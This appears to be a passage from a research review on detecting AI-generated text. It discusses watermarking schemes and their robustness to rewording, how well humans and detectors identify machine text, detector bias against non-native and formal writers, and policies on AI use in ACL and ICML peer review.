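The methods above need access to the model's scores, which companies seldom share. *PostMark* (Chang, Krishna and colleagues, EMNLP 2024) lets a third party mark a finished text. The program computes the text's embedding and uses a secret table to pick a list of words that suit the text's subject. The list is usually 12% as long as the text, so a 250-word text gets 30 words. A second language model then rewrites the text to include them. To check a text, the program builds the list again from that text and counts how many of the words, or close synonyms, appear in it.

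The next table shows detection rates at a 1% false positive rate on continuations of Wikipedia passages, before and after GPT-3.5 reworded them. Chang and colleagues could not apply the green list to GPT-4 because they had no access to its scores.

| Generator | Average entropy per token | PostMark, before / after | Green list, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base version | 3.6 bits | 99.7% / 63.5% | 100% / 74.8% |
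| Llama-3-8B, chat version | 1.6 bits | 99.4% / 46.4% | 98.2% / 21.6% |
| Mistral-7B, chat version | 1.4 bits | 99.2% / 69.2% | 100% / 16.0% |
| GPT-4 | not measured | 99.4% / 59.4% | not applicable |

The green list did better on the base model but much worse on the chat models, whose low entropy leaves few plausible words to choose from. PostMark doesn't depend on entropy, but the words it inserts change the content. Human judges could not reliably pick out these words, but Chang and colleagues found that all the relatively robust watermarks they tested, including their own, made texts less factually accurate.

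PostMark also lacks the guarantee about false positives. The words it inserts suit the subject, so a person writing on the same subject may use some of them. The threshold therefore has to come from a sample of unmarked texts, as it does for an ordinary detector.

*Post-Hoc Watermarking for Robust Detection in Text Generated by Large Language Models* (Hao, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) watermarks text by replacing selected words with synonyms. It appeared at COLING rather than an ACL conference. The detector caught at least 99% of the watermarked texts and wrongly flagged 5% to 9% of the unmarked ones; the test was meant to flag 5%. Each rate comes from only 100 texts.

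### Comparing watermarks at equal strength

Chang and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on SemStamp's advantage. They report a detection rate of 40.8% for the green list on reworded news from OPT-1.3B. Hou and colleagues, using the same model, had measured 17.4% for the green list and 33.9% for SemStamp. The green list probably did better in the later test because Chang and colleagues had tuned it to withstand rewording. A stronger boost makes any green list easier to detect but worsens the text, so a comparison means little unless the watermarks are equally strong.

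In *WaterBench*, an ACL 2024 paper, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2023) adjusted four green-list watermarks until each could be detected in about 95% of marked texts on average. They then measured output quality on nine tasks, from naming a fact to summarising meeting notes. For Llama-2-7B-chat, detection was nearly perfect on long answers but ranged from 80% to 96% on tasks with short ones.

Watermarking lowered average quality scores by 60% to 68%. On open-ended instructions, GPT-4 as judge preferred the unmarked Llama-2 answers to those of an older OpenAI model 54.7% of the time, but preferred the watermarked answers at most 1.1% of the time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had described the effect on quality as negligible, but they didn't need to detect very short answers. Tu and colleagues averaged their detection target over all nine tasks, so the short answers probably required a much stronger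 boost than the long ones needed. Their figures show the loss of quality from marking everything a chatbot writes with one setting, and overstate the loss for essays or articles.

In the benchmark, the ordinary green list wrongly flagged 0.5% of unmarked texts at a threshold of 4, while the formula predicts 0.003%. Repeated phrases are a likely cause. A variant that uses the same green list at every position wrongly flagged 3.1% overall and 7.5% of long answers. The list must keep changing to protect against bias, because with a fixed list a common word such as "the" is always green or always red, and the result depends partly on the writer's vocabulary.

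*MarkLLM* (2024), from the EMNLP demonstrations track, is an open-source toolkit that makes such comparisons easier. It puts nine watermarks in a common framework, with 12 tools for measuring detection, robustness and text quality.

### How well watermarks survive rewording

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), who invented the green list, argued in a follow-up that it is more robust than it appears. For *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, published at ICLR 2024, another machine learning conference outside ACL, they asked 14 graduate students with writing experience to reword marked texts to remove the watermark, and offered gift certificates for the best work. On average, the checker still detected the watermark after about 800 tokens, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. By the formula above, with γ = 0.25, detection at that length requires about 32%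 green tokens instead of the 25% expected in unmarked text. The watermark remains detectable because people reuse names and phrases from the original, and a small surplus of green tokens adds up over a long text.

This result is compatible with the low detection rates in the SemStamp paper. For texts of about 200 tokens that GPT-3.5 had reworded, Kirchenbauer and colleagues report an AUC above 0.85, and Hou and colleagues report 0.83 to 0.88. An AUC in this range looks respectable, but the corresponding detection rate is poor, at 17% to 27% with a 1% false positive rate. Most of the remaining difference is due to text length. Eight hundred tokens is roughly a 600-word essay, and most reviews, emails and forum posts are shorter.

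Both papers tested rewording under particular conditions. *Revisiting the Robustness of Watermarking to Paraphrasing Attacks* (Rastogi and Pruthi, EMNLP 2024) found that rewording can be far more damaging under other conditions.

The broadest comparison is WaterPark, which Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Watermark under Fire*, from the Findings of EMNLP 2025. It tests 10 watermarks against 12 kinds of alteration, from small edits to machine paraphrase. In the main test, at a 1% false positive rate, nine of the ten watermarks were detected in at least 97.8% of unaltered texts. Only three were detected in more than 50% of texts whichever alteration was applied.

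After the heavier of two levels of machine paraphrase, detection rates ranged from 8% to 88%, with the fixed green list highest. The ordinary green list caught 48.5% of the texts, and SynthID-Text, a watermark from Google DeepMind, caught 49.8%. The fixed list is robust because editing the text cannot change which words are on it, but its never changing also caused its false positives in WaterBench. Chang and colleagues add that outsiders can work out a fixed list more easily.

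Small differences between WaterPark's results deserve little weight. Several of the rates for the ordinary green list are multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests that they were calculated from very few texts.

Newer papers at ACL venues still address these trade-offs. The 2026 review *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* lists MorphMark, an adaptive watermark from ACL 2025, and Invisible Entropy, an EMNLP 2025 method for predictable text.

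### Deployment and the law in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a machine-readable form. The Act's transparency duties became binding on 2 August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*), but providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its Claude models (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Readers can seldom check for such marks themselves. On the day the transition period ended, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* that large technology companies were struggling to let people test whether a text came from their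 tools. Scott Aaronson, who formerly worked on watermarking at OpenAI, told Byrne he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

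## Studies of human readers and of writers wrongly flagged

Readers who cannot check a text for a watermark must rely on a detector or their own judgement, and ACL papers have tested both. Human readers' accuracy ranges from chance to nearly perfect, and detectors wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others.

### How well people recognise machine text

Without the coloured overlay, the students in the GLTR study did little better than guessing. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text Is Easiest when Humans Are Fooled* (Ippolito, Duckworth and colleagues, ACL 2020) compared people with automatic detectors on GPT-2 text produced with top-k, nucleus and plain random sampling. Cutting off unlikely words removed the oddities that people notice, which made the text more convincing to them, but detectors caught it more easily because those words were missing. Both people and detectors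 did better on longer excerpts, but even passages of several sentences fooled expert raters more than 30% of the time.

A year later, Clark, August and colleagues asked non-experts to judge stories, news articles and recipes in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, from ACL 2021. Without training, the readers could not tell GPT-3's texts from human ones. The researchers then tried training readers with detailed instructions, annotated examples and paired examples, which raised accuracy to 55% at best.

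*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, ACL 2025) reports a far better result. The researchers hired people to label 300 non-fiction English articles as human or machine-written and to explain each decision in a paragraph. The machine articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. Five of the readers often used language models for writing, and their majority vote was wrong on only one article. These five had no special training or feedback, yet they beat most of the detectors tested, even on texts altered to avoid detection. Their explanations relied heavily on particular words, but also on more complex features that automatic detectors have trouble assessing.

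Pooling the votes helped, but it only works when the readers are already good. If five readers are each right 93% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote will be right 99.7% of the time. If they are all guessing, the majority vote will be no better than chance.

In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (ACL 2026), Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues reported that three annotators with experience in deepfake detection were right only 49%, 45% and 53% of the time. Each judged between 231 and 318 texts from a balanced set of school essays and imitations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Russell and colleagues used the same model, so the generator probably does not explain the difference between the two studies' results.

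The two studies differed in both their readers and their texts. Stowe and colleagues chose readers who had worked on deepfakes, and do not report how often those readers wrote with language models. To produce the texts, the researchers gave Claude the first 20 tokens of a real essay and told it to write like a student between 6th and 12th grade, with some common misspellings. These instructions probably removed much of the vocabulary that Russell's experts looked for. Neither study tested its readers on the other kind of text, so it is unclear which difference mattered more.

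Stowe and colleagues found no significant bias in their annotators' decisions, but the test was weak because the minimum was only 25 human-written essays per annotator for each group. One annotator's decisions differed by about 18 points between better-off and poorer students, and even this difference was not statistically significant.

### The 2023 study of non-native writers

The claim that detectors are biased against non-native writers comes mainly from *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, which Weixin Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues published in 2023 in *Patterns*, a journal outside ACL. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays written by Chinese students for the TOEFL English test and 88 essays by US eighth-graders. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports that the average false positive rate was 61.3% on the TOEFL essays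 and 5.1% on the American ones. The seven detectors unanimously flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays (19.8%).

The proposed explanation was low perplexity. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their sentences more predictable, and a detector that flags predictable text will misclassify their writing as machine-generated. The essays that all seven detectors flagged did have lower perplexity than the rest.

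Weixin Liang's dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (2026), which includes the study, also describes an experiment on word choice. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more native, the detectors flagged fewer of them, even though ChatGPT had rewritten them. When they asked it to simplify the American essays, the detectors flagged more. This is better evidence for the explanation than the comparison between the two groups, because the topic and the original writer stay the same.

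The group comparison has several weaknesses. The writers differed in age, country and assignment as well as native language, and each group had fewer than 100 essays. Eighth-graders also make spelling mistakes, which raise perplexity, so adult native speakers taking the same test might have been flagged more often than the children.

The detectors were also from 2023. Al Ali and colleagues ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same essays. It flagged none of the American essays and 23.1% of the TOEFL essays, well below the 48% that the best detector flagged in 2023. Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with the essays' perplexity, so perplexity, the original explanation, does not seem to account for the remaining bias.

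### English learners in American schools

Stowe and colleagues tested 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by US students in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by English learners. In regressions that controlled for gender, race, economic status, essay length and perplexity, ten detectors were significantly more likely to classify learners' essays as machine-generated, and two were significantly less likely.

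Most of the effects were small. The table first lists the four detectors for which Stowe and colleagues considered the effect of learner status both significant and substantial, then the three most accurate detectors. The last column gives the share of the regression's predictive power that came from learner status.

| Detector | AUC on student essays | Learners' average score, compared with others | Importance of learner status |
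|---|---|---|---|
| DeTeCtive, trained on MAGE | 0.477 | +0.180 | 79.1% |
| Ghostbuster | 0.667 | +0.143 | 6.5% |
| ZipPy | 0.262 | +0.135 | 14.8% |
| BiScope, trained on essays | 0.805 | +0.016 | 5.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.907 | +0.010 | 0.5% |
| Glimpse | 0.948 | +0.047 | 0.9% |
| Desklib | 0.994 | +0.001 | below 0.1% |

The three detectors with the largest gaps were poor at detecting machine-generated text, and two of them did worse than guessing. Desklib, the most accurate, treated learners and other students almost identically. Across all 16 detectors, the more accurate ones tended to depend less on who the writer was, but the correlation was moderate (−0.49).

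Seven detectors flagged non-White learners significantly more often than other students, while only one flagged White learners significantly more often. Part of this difference may come from sample size, since there were 9,443 essays by non-White learners and 1,221 by White learners. A gap for the smaller group has to be about two and a half times as large to count as significant. Economic status had mixed effects, and several detectors flagged poorer students less often than better-off ones.

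*Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, ACL 2025) found that a writer's English proficiency significantly affected the accuracy of all ten detectors tested, but this is not evidence that detectors falsely accuse learners more often. The study took 5,138 essays by 2,569 writers, mostly Asian learners of English, and had 12 language models write counterparts in each writer's style. Its accuracy figures combine human and machine essays, and 92% of the essays were machine-written, so the figures mostly reflect how well detectors catch a model imitating a learner. Accuracy was lowest for native speakers on seven of the ten detectors.

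### Czech essays

At the EACL 2026 student workshop, Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech, with 450 essays by non-native writers who had studied the language for at least two years and 450 by native schoolchildren. The logarithm of perplexity averaged 3.48 for the non-native writers and 3.19 for the children. In the English essays from 2023, the non-native writers had scored lower than the Americans, at 2.50 against 2.99.

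Their explanation is that learners' small vocabulary makes their text more predictable, while their grammatical errors make it less so. Czech has many more word endings to get wrong than English, so errors may matter more in Czech. In line with this, texts by the most proficient non-native writers had lower perplexity than those by the others.

Al Ali and colleagues then tested three detectors. A simple word-count classifier flagged 8.7% of the non-native essays and 6.2% of the native ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. RobeCzech, a Czech relative of RoBERTa, flagged 32.6% and 37.7% respectively. Plagramme, tested on a smaller sample, flagged 2% and 1%. No detector consistently flagged non-native writers' essays more often, though the test on proficient writers had only 29 essays per group.

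RobeCzech had initially seemed biased against non-native writers, flagging 47.6% of their essays and 28.4% of those by native writers. The difference arose because the children's essays contained non-breaking spaces, which the classifier treated as a sign of human writing. When Al Ali and colleagues replaced these with ordinary spaces, the false positive rate on the children's essays rose to 57.6%.

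### The effect of professional editing

In the August 2026 preprint *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim compared each text with an edited version of itself, which reduces the doubt about what else differs when one group of writers is compared with another. They used 135,389 documents by non-native writers of English, mostly academic manuscripts and application essays, from before and after professional editing. The records came from the editing company Wordvice, where one of the three authors works.

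Park and colleagues ran 13 detectors on the documents. On those from 2018 to 2022, which they treated as human-written because ChatGPT was not yet in wide use, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. However, they converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and applied a threshold of 0.5 to all of them, without adjusting it to any human texts. Li and Wan reproduce the false positive rates at the same threshold on RAID's human texts, which the RAID team had not selected for non-native authors. The table compares the two sets of rates. Fast-DetectGPT is a faster version of DetectGPT, and the MAGE detector is a classifier trained on the MAGE collection.

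| Detector | RAID's human texts | Documents before editing | Documents after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| RADAR | 3.5% | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 23.2% | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | not reported | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

At this threshold GLTR flags nearly everyone, so its 99.9% rate is due to a badly set threshold and is not evidence about non-native writers. The threshold alone does not explain RADAR's result, so something about the documents, or about how Park and colleagues converted the score, must have raised its rate from 3.5% to 88.3%.

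The changes after editing are more informative because they do not require a comparison between writers. Editing lowered MAGE's false positive rate and raised Fast-DetectGPT's. MAGE's average score fell more with heavier editing, by 0.032 in the most lightly edited fifth of the documents and by 0.214 in the most heavily edited fifth. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain, because two tables in the preprint give different drops in MAGE's false positive rate for the same period, 9.1 and 13.0 points. The amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in score changes.

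The scores of detectors based on word probabilities mostly rose after editing, which complicates the perplexity explanation. If non-native writing always looked too predictable, editing should make it less predictable and lower those scores. The Czech results suggest that the scores rose because correcting errors makes a text more predictable. In the 2023 experiment, ChatGPT had been asked for richer vocabulary, which makes a text less predictable.

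The study by Park and colleagues shows that detectors react to style. It cannot show whether detectors flag non-native academics more often than native ones, because it had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison.

### Formal writing and writing conditions

Correcting errors can raise a score because a trained classifier may also be measuring predictability. Smirnov (2026) argues this in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, a preprint from May. On this account, training mostly amplifies a measure of how typical a text is, which the underlying language model already contains, and this measure also allows the classifier to recognise text from unfamiliar generators. When Smirnov matched human and machine texts on this measure, the AUC on unfamiliar generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

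An ideal test would compare two probabilities:

evidence for a machine = P(text | machine) / P(text | human)

A simple perplexity detector in effect uses only the numerator of the ratio. It measures how easily a model could have written a sentence, but not how easily a careful person could have. Smirnov measured how often detection scores rank formal human writing as more machine-like than informal human writing, where 0.5 means no difference between the two. The result was 0.870 for a score based on GLTR's word ranks. It was 0.454 for Binoculars and 0.328 for Fast-DetectGPT, which both correct for how predictable the passage should be.

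If this argument is right, fluent, formal native speakers are the writers most likely to be wrongly flagged. With a threshold that detected 90% of machine texts of a familiar kind, one of Smirnov's classifiers flagged 5.5% of formal student essays. With a threshold that detected 90% of text from unfamiliar generators, it flagged 69% of formal human writing. Essays by non-native speakers were easier to separate from machine text, but correcting their grammar raised the classifier's estimated probability that they were AI-written by 0.15 to 0.21.

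Smirnov concludes that a detector cannot both generalise to new generators and be fair to formal writers. None of six families of remedies achieved both, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. It depends on the assumption that a single measure causes the false positives. Smirnov also reports that training on formal human texts helps, though this requires collecting labelled examples for every group of writers. The preprint gives a correlation of −0.85 between fairness and generalisation across 56 detectors, but the plot leaves out 20 detectors that did badly on both, which would make any trade-off look stronger.

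Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, argues that strict assignments, editorial rules and templates push people towards the kind of regular writing that detectors classify as machine-generated. To isolate the effect of the assignment, Kirichenko had the same models write Russian texts on the same subjects under differently worded instructions. The wording changed the scores of all four detection methods, three in one direction and the fourth in the other. On the human texts, one classifier's median false positive rate was 6.6% for scientific prose and 3.8% overall.

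This suggests another reason to doubt the 2023 comparison, since a timed language test is a much stricter assignment than most. But Kirichenko's controlled experiment used only machine-written texts, and the study did not compare native and non-native writers. In the human texts, formality and genre always varied together, so either could explain the higher rate on scientific prose.

### Where the claim of bias holds

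There is good evidence that the detectors of 2023 were biased against non-native writers on English test essays, and one newer commercial detector still shows a smaller bias on the same essays. Many detectors are also biased on American school essays, but the effect is large mainly in detectors that work badly anyway. Detectors did not show this bias on the Czech essays, and the editing study alone is not enough to judge whether they show it on academic manuscripts.

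Detectors can harm learners even when the average bias is small. The SemEval systems flagged many student essays simply because the systems had been trained on other kinds of text. A school cannot tell from a published average how a detector will treat its own students, so it would need to measure the false positive rate on their essays. A watermark with a changing green list largely avoids the problem.

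### AI text in the field's own peer reviews

Researchers at ACL venues also face the problem as authors and reviewers. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (ICML 2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that a language model had written or substantially modified 16.9% of the sentences in EMNLP 2023 peer reviews.

Their method does not classify individual reviews. It compares word frequencies in human reviews from before ChatGPT with those in reviews that a model wrote for the same purpose. It then finds the mixture of the two that best fits the new reviews:

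frequency in new reviews = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × machine frequency

Here α is the share of machine-modified sentences. Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 10 of every 1,000 machine sentences, and in 190 of 100,000 new sentences. Then α is 10%, because 90,000 human sentences contribute 90 uses and 10,000 machine sentences contribute 100. A real estimate combines many words. In reviews for ICLR 2024, "meticulous" was 34.7 times as likely to appear in a sentence as before, according to Liang's dissertation.

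The same example shows why the estimate cannot justify accusing an individual author. People wrote 90 of the 190 sentences containing the word, so accusing the author of each one would be wrong 47% of the time. The teacher who received few machine-written essays was often wrong about a flagged essay for a similar reason. Such errors do not matter for an estimate of the whole conference, as long as the word frequencies are right.

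On mixtures of human and machine reviews from three other conferences, the estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share. Using ChatGPT only for proofreading could not explain the increase after its release. The EMNLP estimate is somewhat less certain because the validation data included no EMNLP reviews from before ChatGPT. If reviewers in language technology have always used different words from those in machine learning, that difference could account for part of the 16.9%.

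ACL reviewers may use language models for paraphrasing, grammar checks and proofreading, but not for the content of a review, according to *The original post from EMNLP 2025*, a reposted notice about that conference. Since May 2025, submitting LLM-generated reviews has been one of the offences for which ACL Rolling Review, the system that handles reviewing for ACL conferences, can deem a reviewer "highly irresponsible". Such reviewers may lose the right to submit papers, or to commit reviewed ones to a conference, in the next cycle. The programme chairs and the system's editors-in-chief consider cases reported by other chairs.

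ICML enforced a stricter rule in 2026. Its organisers found that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models had used them in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, and rejected 497 papers as a result. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* explains that the organisers did not use generic AI-text detectors and that a person checked every case.

ACL has acted on citations of non-existent work in papers, a sign of careless AI use that anyone can verify. In the final checks for ACL 2026, it found over 100 accepted papers with such citations. An automated system flagged suspicious references, and senior members of the programme committee confirmed that the cited works did not exist. The rule against invented references applies whether a person or a language model invented them, so the committee did not have to decide who had written the text.
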